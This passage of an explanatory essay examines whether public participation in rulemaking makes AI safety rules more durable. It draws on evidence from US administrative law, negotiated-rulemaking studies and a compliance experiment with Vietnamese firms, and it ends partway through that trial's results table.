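# Does procedural legitimacy make AI safety rules last?

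## What do procedural legitimacy and durability mean?

Procedural legitimacy is people's acceptance of a rule because of how it was made: whom its makers heard, how openly they worked, and how much the people they heard influenced the text. Durability is a rule's capacity to stay in force, survive in court, avoid being weakened, and be obeyed. Many writers on law and democracy expect procedural legitimacy to make rules more durable, reasoning that people obey and defend rules they had a say in. This expectation now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) because governments and companies have begun to write safety rules for it. Some of these rules follow long public consultation, while others are written by small groups of officials or company staff.

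Two American rules illustrate the contrast between the two ways of working. Most federal rules pass through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes written comments and answers the main ones in the final rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used this procedure for the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's flagship climate policy, and received 4,383,713 comments. That is the highest count that *Public Pressure*, a study of who writes to agencies and why, reports for any rule between 2005 and 2020. The Department of Agriculture used the same procedure for a rule on honey labels and received ten comments or fewer, which left the matter to a few officials and the few people who wrote in. Despite the wide participation in the Clean Power Plan, the EPA opened a file on repealing it in 2017, which drew another 1,853,582 comments.

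### Legitimacy, legality and results

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) asked what could give people a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against their own wishes. He found two answers in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy (government by the people), they should obey because the decision grew out of their own preferences. Under output legitimacy (government for the people), they should obey because government solves problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot. The two can be at odds. Scharpf thought government by consensus had excellent input legitimacy, but that where preferences conflict, the search for agreement may block every effective solution.

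Vivien Schmidt, a scholar of European politics, thought this scheme left out the process that turns demands on a political system into decisions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) applied the word "throughput", taken from systems theory, to this "black box". Throughput legitimacy depends on how efficient, accountable and transparent the process is, and on how open it is to organised citizens. Scholars often assume that good results can offset thin participation, or the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that good procedure can't offset bad results or a lack of participation, while bad procedure can discredit both results and participation. If they are right, careful consultation gives a rule only modest protection, and skipping it has a larger effect when people notice.

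From here on, procedural legitimacy covers Schmidt's throughput and the part of Scharpf's input that concerns a single rule. Schmidt concedes that the line between throughput and input is blurry. A campaign group, for example, contributes to throughput when it works inside the decision process and to input when it presses its members' concerns from outside. Legitimacy of results is people's acceptance of a rule because it works or because they like what it does. In practice it is hard to tell apart from procedural legitimacy, since people who like a rule have a reason to call the process fair.

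Scharpf was writing about what ought to bind people, but durability depends more on what they believe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham in treating legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. In his main example, social media platforms gave people far more access to information and audiences but still met a crisis of trust, because the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. This is one reading of a messy history and not a test, but it makes it plausible that an institution can perform well without people accepting its authority.

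Legality is another separate concept. A rule is legal when its makers had the power to make it and followed the steps the law required, and those steps may include very little public consultation. US statutes allow agencies to skip public comment in some circumstances, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes officials relying on such exceptions to deregulate quickly. Consulting the public, however widely, also doesn't give an agency legal power it otherwise lacks. Faizer's *Input, Throughput, and Output Legitimacy* recounts how a federal appeals court ended the long fight over net neutrality, the policy that internet providers may not slow or block particular websites. The court interpreted the Communications Act for itself and decided that broadband lay outside the regulator's authority.

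Legal form alone can also lead people to accept a rule. Abiri cites a study of Chinese respondents in which legal form, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised the perceived legitimacy even of online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to speak, raised it more. So when the public accepts a statute, the consultation behind it may not be the reason.

### Four questions about participation

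Participation is wide when most affected groups could influence a rule's text before its makers finalized it, and narrow when only a few officials, firms or experts could. Most real cases fall in between. *The Environmental Performance of Participatory and Collaborative Governance* (Newig, Challies and colleagues, 2017) splits participation into breadth, the quality of communication, and the power that participants hold over the decision. These vary independently. A referendum, for example, gives voters great power with hardly any joint discussion. Adding timing gives four questions to ask about any rule: who took part, how early, how openly, and whether the text changed.

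The number of public comments on a rule is a poor guide to who took part. Between 2005 and 2020 American agencies invited comments on 42,426 rulemaking files, and according to *Public Pressure*, 816 of them, all targets of organised campaigns, drew 99% of the comments. Nearly all of those were form letters. A hundred advocacy organisations mobilised over 80% of all comments, while more than a third of proposed rules drew none. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, accept that anyone may comment but deny that the result is representative in the sense that American democracy usually values. Newig and colleagues similarly distinguish an open process, which takes whoever turns up, from an inclusive one, whose organisers seek out missing groups and may pay their costs, so a well-chosen panel of thirty people can be more inclusive than a file with a million letters.

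The timing of public participation matters because drafts become harder to change. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Robust Public Participation Makes for Better Regulations* notes that by the time an agency publishes a proposal, its staff have already settled details as small as whether a sentence says "shall" or "may". Negotiated rulemaking, another US procedure, involves outsiders earlier, though usually only a few of them. Representatives of affected groups try to agree on a draft before the agency publishes one.

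A process is open if outsiders could see the drafts, the comments and the officials' reasons while there was still time to object. Abiri wants rule-makers to publish what they proposed, what they changed and why. More openness does not always make a process look better. Schmidt and Wood observe that it can expose how few groups were included.

The hardest question to answer is whether participation changed the text. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, sentence by sentence, looking only at sentences that require, forbid or permit something. About 32% of the proposed obligations reappeared in recognisable form. Agencies dropped roughly 13,700, modified 2,050 and added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the draft. The share that survived ranged from 19% at the Interior Department to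 57% at the Treasury.

So texts do change a great deal between draft and final rule. Leahey's method cannot show whether comments caused the changes, and it can count a thoroughly reworded obligation as a lost one. In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro found that agencies writing high-profile rules made changes in response to more than half of commenters' requests for clearer wording, but to a much smaller share of their requests for a different policy. Good evidence of influence therefore links a particular comment to a particular clause, and it is stronger if the clause mattered to someone.

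### Four parts of durability

A durable rule stays in force, survives court challenges, keeps its strength, and is obeyed. A rule can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a government can keep a rule in force but halve its penalties, or a court can uphold a rule that most firms ignore. Rollback means openly undoing a rule by repealing, replacing or delaying it, or by amending it to make it weaker. Evasion is less visible, since the rule remains in force but people don't do what it requires.

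*The durability–flexibility dialectic* (Jordan and Moore, 2022), a study of European climate policy, found no agreed minimum for how long a policy must last to count as durable, though scholars often assume at least one electoral cycle. GOVTRAN's *Durable climate policies for turbulent times* puts the ideal at two electoral cycles, but considers even that too short for climate change. Most rules for frontier AI are too young to have met either standard, so any verdict on their durability has to be provisional.

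Jordan and Moore also distinguish the durability of a policy's instruments, its goals and its outcomes, which helps avoid counting every amendment as a rollback. The European Union first aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, then by 40% by 2030, and later raised the 2030 target to 55%. Counting amendments would make this policy look unstable, although each change tightened it.

It is also a mistake to admire a rule merely because it is old. Policies drift when the world changes but their text does not: a welfare benefit loses value to inflation, or a climate rule takes no account of new technology. Jordan and Moore give the EU's Common Agricultural Policy as an example of a policy that may be too firmly locked in, and they raise the democratic concern that very durable policies can fail to adjust when voters change their minds. A rule may also be weak from the start. If it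 requires almost nothing of anyone, nobody has a reason to repeal it, sue over it or break it, so it can last for decades with perfect compliance. An AI safety rule written for the dangers of one year's models could likewise survive while doing little about later ones. Lawmakers can guard against drift with review clauses, which require a reassessment at a set date, or sunset clauses, which can end a measure automatically. A planned revision under such a clause counts against durability only if it leaves the rule weaker.

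### Five ways participation could help a rule last

Good procedure can help a rule last by helping it survive in court. American agencies must consider and respond to significant comments. Levin explains in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal* Forum that the Supreme Court has described this duty as a procedural requirement in its own right. An agency that has already answered an objection in writing is better placed when a challenger raises it in court. But the duty also helps opponents, because each additional comment is another one the agency could fail to answer properly. *Writing Adverse Comments* (2026), a guide to drafting comments that will support a later lawsuit, starts from the premise that failing to address one serious point can be enough to invalidate the whole rule.

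Evidence for this route would include higher survival rates for rules with wide participation than for comparable rules without it, and judgments in which the court relies on the agency's answers. Raw win rates are weak evidence because litigants choose which rules to challenge. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published federal cases, similarly cautions against inferring cause and effect from agencies' wins and losses.

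Participation could also make people more willing to comply. Abiri relies here on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey partly because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, and that they accept even unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a voice and a clear explanation. The best evidence would come from experiments that keep the rule identical, vary only how people made it, and measure behaviour when nobody is checking. Surveys of approval are weaker evidence, since a person can approve of a rule and still break it. Rules for frontier models also bind companies, and a firm with lawyers and competitors may not respond to fair treatment the way individuals do. Newig and colleagues note that consultation sometimes erodes trust or sets off new conflicts.

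A rule can also last because a coalition forms around it. Groups that spent months working on a text have a reason to come back when somebody tries to undo it. Jordan and Moore (2020), in *Durable by Design?*, credit the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider with the idea that some policies last because they build their own support, and they warn that a policy can equally strengthen its opponents. Supporters also drift away. *Policy Influence*, a companion study to *Public Pressure*, quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson on agencies that were created by a popular movement's attack on an industry and must face that industry alone when the movement loses interest.

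Evidence for the coalition route would be that groups that helped draft a rule later made sacrifices to oppose its repeal. Even then, they might have opposed repeal without being consulted, because they already had money or principles at stake.

Participation can also make a rule last in a less political way, by giving officials better information. The people who run a plant, or live next to it, know things about it that officials do not, and a rule that uses their knowledge should produce fewer absurd results and less pressure to amend it. Form letters don't help with this, because identical texts add no new technical information. A more open process does not always improve a rule either. Newig and colleagues point out that environmental groups usually have fewer resources than their opponents, so opening the process can leave environmental concerns weaker than before. To show this happening,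 a researcher would have to trace a comment to a changed clause, and then show that the rule performed better or needed fewer waivers and corrections. Such a rule would last because of its results, even if the public never learned that anyone had been consulted.

Finally, wide participation might make repeal politically riskier, because a minister who scraps a rule that many people worked on can expect them to notice. Legal limits can also make repeal harder, whoever took part. Evidence for the effect of participation is hard to collect because it consists largely of repeals that never happened. The most persuasive evidence would be records of officials who wanted to undo a rule but held back for fear of the reaction, while they undid similar rules that few people had helped to write. The 1.85 million comments on repealing the Clean Power Plan show that people were paying attention, but not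 that the officials pressing for repeal suffered any political harm.

### Why raw repeal rates mislead

Comparing the repeal rates of rules with wide and narrow participation is a hard way to test whether procedural legitimacy makes rules last, because participation rises with salience, the amount of public and political attention a rule attracts. Controversial rules draw many commenters, but they also draw lawsuits, hostile campaigns and promises of repeal.

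This can badly distort the comparison, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 controversial rules and 100 quiet ones. Wide participation cuts the repeal rate from 40% to 30% for controversial rules and from 8% to 6% for quiet ones, so it prevents a quarter of repeals in both groups. Suppose 80 of the controversial rules had wide participation, but only 20 of the quiet ones did.

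| Invented data | Number of rules | Repeal rate | Expected repeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial, wide participation | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| Controversial, narrow participation | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Quiet, wide participation | 20 | 6% | 1.2 |
| Quiet, narrow participation | 80 | 8% | 6.4 |
| All rules with wide participation | 100 | about 25% | 25.2 |
| All rules with narrow participation | 100 | about 14% | 14.4 |

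In this invented world, consultation protected every kind of rule, but someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that it nearly doubles the risk of repeal. The error arises because four in five of the rules with wide participation were controversial, against one in five of the others. Comparing equally controversial rules removes the error. If all 200 rules had wide participation, 18% would be repealed, compared with 24% if all had narrow participation.

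In real data, rules don't come labeled as controversial or quiet. Researchers often have to infer controversy from the number of comments, which is also the easiest measure of participation, so adjusting for controversy can remove the differences in participation they want to study. Participation can also create the controversy. *Public Pressure* reports that campaigns often raise attention to an agency's policy by several orders of magnitude. In the invented example, an open consultation that made a quiet rule controversial would raise its risk of repeal from 8% to 30%, but a comparison within each group would miss that increase.

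Like salience, vested interests and legal form tend to accompany wide participation and could also explain why a rule lasts. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which a researcher decides who has a say. The next best comes from pairs of similar rules where something unrelated to controversy, such as a statutory deadline, determined how much consultation took place. Most of the historical record offers neither, but historians can use the detail in court opinions, lobbying records and enforcement files to tell whether any of the five routes was at work.

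## Do courts protect rules that more people helped to write?

An American agency must normally use notice and comment to repeal a rule that was made that way. It must also give its reasons, and people harmed by the repeal can ask a court to check that it did both. These legal protections are the same for a rule that drew ten comments as for one that drew four million. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that judges cannot require wider participation than the statutes do.

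Executive orders have no such protection. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without having to consult anyone. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

Two Supreme Court cases set the standard for justifying a repeal. In *State Farm* (1983), the Reagan administration had rescinded a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It argued that nearly all manufacturers would choose belts that drivers could detach, so the rule would save few lives. The Court rejected the repeal, chiefly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and held that repealing a rule requires a fuller explanation than declining to make one. *Fox* (2009) limited this duty. An agency needs good reasons and a policy that the statute permits, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain the change in more detail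 if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact or disrupts the plans of people who relied on the old policy.

Participation can matter indirectly through this last condition. Commenters put facts into the file, the agency bases its findings on the file, and a later administration has to address those findings. But one good cost study from a single commenter would do more to protect a rule this way than a million form letters.

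### Ways around notice and comment

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule within roughly sixty working days, with simple majorities and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a new statute permits it. The Act mostly threatens rules that an outgoing administration finishes late. Congress first used it in March 2001 to cancel a rule on strain injuries at work, even though the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had held weeks of public hearings before issuing the rule four months earlier.

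The law also lets agencies skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning that the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) explains that courts have treated this exception as an emergency power. Agencies also used it where they had no choice left to make, for example when a court had already declared a rule unlawful and they only had to delete it.

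Since 2025 the administration has stretched the second use. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, a presidential memorandum argued that recent Supreme Court opinions allowed agencies to repeal certain rules immediately. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, encouraged agencies to look for "facially unlawful" rules and to skip public comment when removing them. Unlike in earlier practice, the agency rather than a court decides that the rule is unlawful. The law blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) takes the opposite view, that an agency should use notice and comment to repeal a rule made that way.

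Officials have widened other exceptions. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed rules under which recipients of federal grants could be liable for policies with discriminatory effects, even without discriminatory intent. It invited no comments before or after, because the law exempts matters relating to grants. The State Department announced that the foreign affairs exemption covers all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, data and technology across the border. Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook* describes how the Department of Homeland Security then relied on that interpretation for its own rules.

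Agencies often skipped notice and comment before 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that they had published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of minor ones between 2003 and 2010. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, in which about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025 went without notice and comment. The newer development is that agencies are using exceptions to the notice-and-comment requirement to undo substantive protections.

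The main attraction of rolling back a rule without taking comments first is speed. An interim final rule, for instance, takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz report an estimate that agencies never finalised about 60% of the interim final rules published since the early 1990s. Such a rollback can extend a compliance deadline before any judge reviews it, and a later ruling can't restore the months of compliance already lost.

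Courts have stopped some of these attempts. In 2026 a federal court in Washington struck down much of a rule that would have made many people facing deportation lose their appeals automatically. The court rejected the claim that the rule was only a matter of internal procedure, and the government has appealed. A judge in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on visa applications for skilled workers, partly for lack of public comment. However, The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) notes that another federal court had upheld the same fee.

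### How often rollbacks lost

The first Trump administration tried to undo many of its predecessor's rules. It won only 23% of the lawsuits challenging its agencies' policies, according to *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021). Earlier studies covering several decades had found that agencies won about 70% of the time.

Other tallies gave even lower figures because they counted different things. In October 2018, Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* counted only deregulatory rules and found one win against 18 cases that the administration had lost or abandoned. Taylor (2020) reported that the administration had won 28 of 165 challenges (17%) by December 2020, in a tally that counts policies withdrawn after a lawsuit as losses. Defenders of the administration complained in The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) that this tally also recorded a loss whenever a judge found any flaw,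 even though courts often let flawed policies take effect anyway. The objection to the exact percentage is fair, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than forty points.

Davis Noll also examined some common explanations for the administration's defeats. The administration appealed few of its defeats and lost many of those appeals. Its results did not improve as officials gained experience. It did better before judges appointed by Republican presidents, but still far worse than agencies normally do.

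The most common reason agencies lost was that they had acted outside their statutory powers. Others lost because they had skipped notice and comment or reasoned poorly. Several Obama-era rules had analyses showing benefits far above costs, so an agency repealing one had to explain why it was giving up those benefits, and some did not. In these cases the original record protected the rule, as one would expect from *Fox*. But the protection came from the analysis, and the tally doesn't show whether rules with more comments fared better. Agencies were also not much more likely to lose over public comment than over statutory authority. A breakdown in Bloomberg Law put the government's win rate at 24% in disputes over notice and comment and 30% in disputes over statutory authority.

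These figures reflect one administration's carelessness as much as the strength of the old rules. A government that followed the required steps, answered objections and stayed within the statute could expect to win more often. Even unlawful rollbacks can last for years. In March 2026, a judge vacated four first-term rules, some dating from 2019, that had weakened protection for endangered species. Litigation over the second term is still growing. Challenges to federal rollbacks and funding freezes made up 20% of the climate cases filed in the US in 2025, up from 13% in the first term, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s ‘Unprecedented’ Regulatory Rollbacks Fuel Surge in Protective Climate Lawsuits*.

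### What the end of Chevron deference changed

Until 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of it, a rule called Chevron deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still give weight to a well-argued agency view.

The older standard, Chevron, seems to have helped agencies. In one study of federal appeals courts that Davis Noll cites, agencies won 77% of cases when judges applied Chevron and 56% when they used the weaker standard that survives today. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the cases, since judges chose which standard to apply.

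For 23 years, an agency that had consulted the public could expect more deference from courts on legal questions than one that hadn't. In *Mead* (2001), the Court had tied Chevron deference largely to the procedure an agency used, so an interpretation adopted after notice and comment usually qualified and an informal letter usually didn't. The change ended that advantage, although careful consultation may still make an agency's reading more persuasive.

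*Loper Bright* makes a rule safer if it rests on the best reading of its statute, because a new administration can no longer reverse it just by choosing another reasonable reading. A rule that rests on a doubtful reading is more exposed, however many people helped to write it. Agencies have asked courts to strike down rules they inherited, arguing that their predecessors exceeded their powers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused one such request, over a 2024 limit on soot (Daly, 2026, *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid To Deregulate Deadly Soot Pollution*).

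### Did negotiated rules attract fewer lawsuits?

Negotiated rulemaking is a more direct test, because its supporters promised that groups that agreed on a draft would have little reason to sue. In the 1990s, a White House review of government performance claimed that negotiation had cut the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80% to 20%.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked the court dockets and found both numbers wrong. The 80% figure came from speeches by a former head of the EPA, not from any analysis. Between 1987 and 1991 the agency issued 1,568 rules, leaving out minor corrections, and faced 411 cases in the appeals courts, a rate of 26%. More important rules attract more suits, so Coglianese also looked at 220 significant rules on air pollution and hazardous waste from 1980 to 1991. Challengers sued over 77 of them, or 35%. Of the twelve rules the EPA had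 completed through negotiation, at least six ended up in court.

Negotiated rules had a litigation rate of 50%, against 35% for comparable rules, but the 50% comes from only twelve rules. Suppose each of these had the same independent chance, p, of drawing a lawsuit. The probability that exactly k of them would do so is C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to pick k rules out of twelve. Adding this up from k = 6 to k = 12 gives the chance that six or more of the twelve would draw lawsuits, a result at least as bad as the one Coglianese found.

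| Assumed chance of a lawsuit for each rule | Expected lawsuits among 12 rules | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the White House claim for negotiated rules) | 2.4 | about 1 in 50 |
| 26% (all EPA rules) | 3.1 | about 1 in 15 |
| 35% (significant air and waste rules) | 4.2 | about 1 in 5 |

At the 35% rate, six or more lawsuits would occur by chance about one time in five, so the data don't establish that negotiation provoked litigation. But they do make the promised 20% rate hard to believe.

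Coglianese argued that the EPA tended to negotiate its less contentious rules, which would bias the comparison in favour of negotiation. Official guidance told agencies to negotiate when the parties were few, agreement was likely and nobody would have to give up a fundamental value, and the EPA kept its largest programmes out of the process. However, four of the twelve negotiated rules counted as "major", mostly because of their cost. Challengers sued over three of those four, compared with 57% of major air and waste rules generally, and over three of the other eight, compared with 30% of other significant rules. At those general rates, there would have been between four and five lawsuits instead of six.

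The individual cases explain why agreement did not prevent suits. Some challengers had been left outside the room. At the Grand Canyon, the EPA first proposed that a coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70%. The owners and environmental groups then negotiated a 90% cut, measured over a full year, which gave the station more flexibility, and President George H. W. Bush celebrated the deal at the canyon. Five water and irrigation districts that bought electricity from the station sued, fearing higher bills. They lost. (The EPA did not count this as a formal negotiated rulemaking, so it isn't among the twelve.)

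Newspapers praised the EPA's rule on cleaner petrol as another model agreement. Tank-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made them liable for fuel they only transported, and won a settlement promising changes. Venezuela and Brazil, whose refiners faced different requirements, challenged the rule at the World Trade Organization and won. In the wood furniture negotiations, manufacturers, coating suppliers and environmental groups agreed to list some chemicals as "of potential concern", even though the industry did not use them. Three chemical trade associations that had taken no part sued over the list.

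Groups that had taken part in negotiations also sued. The Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry group, signed a limited statement of consensus on asbestos in schools and then challenged the final rule, which the court upheld. The American Petroleum Institute had negotiated the petrol rule but sued within ten days of its publication because the EPA planned to publish refiners' individual baseline data. A water utilities' association sued over monitoring requirements that it said had not appeared in the proposal, then withdrew when talks with the agency made progress. It had sued partly to preserve its option to challenge the rule, since the statute allowed only 45 days to file. A group that sues may therefore be less hostile to a rule than it appears. Challengers brought 322 cases over EPA rules in the federal appeals court in Washington between 1979 and 1990. The parties dropped 47%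 of them, and only 29% reached a decision by a panel of judges.

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act forbids judges to defer to negotiated rules more than to other rules. Only two of the six cases reached a ruling. The agency won one outright and had to reconsider part of the rule in the other. Conventional EPA rules fare about the same in court.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who had done most to develop negotiated rulemaking, objected to these findings. According to *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000), Harter argued that Coglianese had mismeasured how long the negotiations took and had counted one that the agency abandoned. More importantly, Harter said that none of the challenged rules reflected the participants' consensus, so either the EPA's departure from the agreement or some part of the rule outside it had provoked the suits. *Assessing the Advocacy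 of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001) replied that the evidence did not support these criticisms.

Harter's point somewhat weakens the idea that negotiation itself fails, and it fits the water utilities' complaint. It fits the wood furniture rule less well, since the parties had agreed to the list that outsiders attacked. Whether the deal or the agency's later changes caused the trouble also hardly matters to anyone who wants a rule to last. An agency cannot promise in advance to adopt what a committee agrees on, because it must still take public comments and obey the statute.

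Freeman and Langbein thought lawsuits were the wrong thing to measure. They drew on interviews with more than 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, and with participants in six conventional rulemakings that researchers had matched for subject, complexity and depth of disagreement. The negotiators gave an average overall rating of 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 79% gave a positive rating. They were more satisfied with the final rule than people in conventional rulemakings, even after the researchers controlled for the type of rule, the participant's affiliation and how much the participant's organisation gained. Nearly a fifth of the conventional participants, but none of the negotiators, said they had learned nothing new.

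Freeman and Langbein call this a "legitimacy benefit", meaning that the rule became more acceptable to those who helped to develop it. This is good evidence that taking part can change how insiders regard a rule, though people who spend months on something have reasons to speak well of it. The evidence does not cover outsiders, who brought several of the lawsuits. Among environmental groups, 42% found the decision to join difficult, compared with 23% of businesses, mainly because of the resources it took. The most striking result for durability is that the two kinds of rule ended up in court at about the same rate, even though satisfaction rose.

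Agencies now rarely negotiate rules with the affected parties. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, still see a use for negotiation where those parties are easy to identify and likely to make concessions. They accept the criticism about time and litigation in some cases but not in others. A committee of about 25 people is better suited to a rule for stove makers than to a rule that affects a whole economy.

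### Do more comments win more votes?

*Why Do Courts Defer to Administrative Agency Judgment?* (Judge-Lord, 2016) tries to measure directly how participation affects judges. It compares Supreme Court votes in administrative law cases with the number of comments each rule received, which ranged from 14 to more than 75,000. Justices sided with the agency more often when a rule had received more comments. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of comments was 0.282 (standard error 0.111). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such work, a tenfold increase in comments nearly doubles the odds that a justice sides with the agency, which would raise an even chance to roughly two in three.

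The sample contained only 134 votes, which came from about fifteen cases because up to nine justices vote in each. Votes on the same rule share the same number of comments and much else, so they provide far less information than 134 separate decisions would. Two or three unusual cases could produce the whole pattern.

It made no detectable difference whether most comments favoured the agency or opposed it, which also casts doubt on the idea that justices were rewarding public support. Judge-Lord suggests that the number of comments may reflect how prominent an issue is, and that agencies take more care over their science and procedure on prominent issues, which helps their rules survive. If so, the comments are a sign of a well-prepared rule and need not have made it any stronger.

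The rules made by notice and comment did worse in court than comparable policies that agencies had made in other ways. Across 353 votes on the two groups, the odds of a vote for the agency were about a third as high for the notice-and-comment rules. Judge-Lord found a similar disadvantage in a sample of 175 appeals court decisions, which makes it less likely that the Supreme Court was just picking out bad rules to overturn. Notice and comment may hurt agencies in court because each additional legal step gives challengers another chance to find a mistake.

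Judge-Lord now leads a larger project at the University of Michigan, covering Supreme Court cases from 1980 to 2024 and tracing each back to the original rulemaking. Preliminary findings, reported in *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026), suggest that policies are more resilient when diverse people and groups took part, and more vulnerable when agencies relied on formal steps without broad engagement. If this holds up, it would be the best evidence so far that wide participation helps rules in court. In January 2026 the team was still analysing the data and had two articles in preparation. The project will face the same difficulty with salience, because issues that attract diverse commenters also attract better-prepared lawyers and more careful officials.

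### Bagley's case against procedure

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley disputes two standard defences of elaborate administrative procedure: that it makes unelected agencies legitimate, and that it stops powerful interests from capturing them. Bagley argues that people accept government mainly when it seems competent, prompt, responsive and fair, so procedures that slow agencies down can weaken that acceptance. Bagley also argues that well-funded groups are the best placed to exploit every extra step.

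In effect, Bagley argues that legitimacy of results matters more than procedural legitimacy. Freeman and Langbein partly answer this, since their participants' satisfaction did not depend only on what they gained. But those participants were professionals who sat at a table with officials, so their experience is weak evidence about how the wider public feels when an agency publishes a draft that few people read.

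The claim that procedure slows agencies down is hard to test. Coglianese used averages of about 1,108 days for conventional EPA rules and 1,013 for negotiated ones, while Harter estimated that negotiation cut the time by about 32%. These figures don't isolate the delay that notice and comment causes, because both kinds of rule went through it. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied large numbers of federal rules and found little sign that procedural requirements unduly prevent agencies from acting or, in most cases, from acting in good time. Bagley's side can answer that such studies cover only the rules that agencies attempted, and that officials who expect years of work and a lawsuit may never start.

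Defenders of procedure can also point out that it slows repeal. If undoing an EPA rule took as long as making one, about three years, a president who began on the first day would have one year left in the term to defend the repeal in court. Much of the delay that frustrates people who want new rules also keeps old ones in force. People who want fewer rules can also argue for less procedure on grounds of efficiency. From 1971, the federal health department invited comments even on some matters where the law did not require it. It ended that policy in March 2025, saying that the extra obligations imposed costs and made it less able to adapt quickly.

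Procedure protects a rule only against formal repeal, though. An administration that finds repeal too slow can leave the rule in place but stop enforcing it, and courts have rarely reviewed such decisions since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The rule's effect then depends on whether people and companies obey it voluntarily.

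## Do people obey and accept rules more when they are consulted?

Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, and argued from their answers that fair treatment makes people more willing to obey. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he also argued that fear of punishment explains obedience less than people assume.

If Tyler's account holds for firms, a firm that officials consulted on a draft should comply more than a similar firm they ignored, even if inspectors rarely visit and the final rule is no more favourable to it. If firms only weigh the cost of complying against the likely fine, consultation should make no difference unless it changes the rule or the chance of getting caught. How long a rule lasts depends on which account is true, because evasion can weaken a rule that nobody has repealed, as illegal production of the banned gas CFC-11 showed.

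### A trial with 1,200 Vietnamese firms

The fullest test on firms is Malesky and Taussig's field experiment, reported in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. They worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the state, which was collecting firms' views on a draft rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. Since 2008 Vietnamese law has required ministries to post drafts for at least 60 days of public comment, but many ministries ignore it. The labour ministry estimated that fewer than one in ten firms obeyed the rules on worker safety, according to *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

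The researchers started from a tax register of 18,701 firms in and around Hanoi. By telephone they identified 2,635 that were still active and used dangerous chemicals, and 1,200 of these agreed to take part. Between October 2014 and January 2015 a team visited each firm, insisting on speaking to the chief executive where possible. The researchers randomly assigned firms to three groups. The control group watched a video about the chamber's work. The informed group received the draft rule and watched a video about the eleven clauses likely to cost firms most. The consulted group received the same draft and video, then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it.

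About thirteen months later, experienced chemical safety auditors who did not know the purpose of the study went back to the firms and offered free advice on complying. Around 30% of each group had dropped out by then, leaving 830 firms.

| | Control | Informed | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the first visit | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms interviewed again | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
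| Let auditors onto the factory floor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average compliance score, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |

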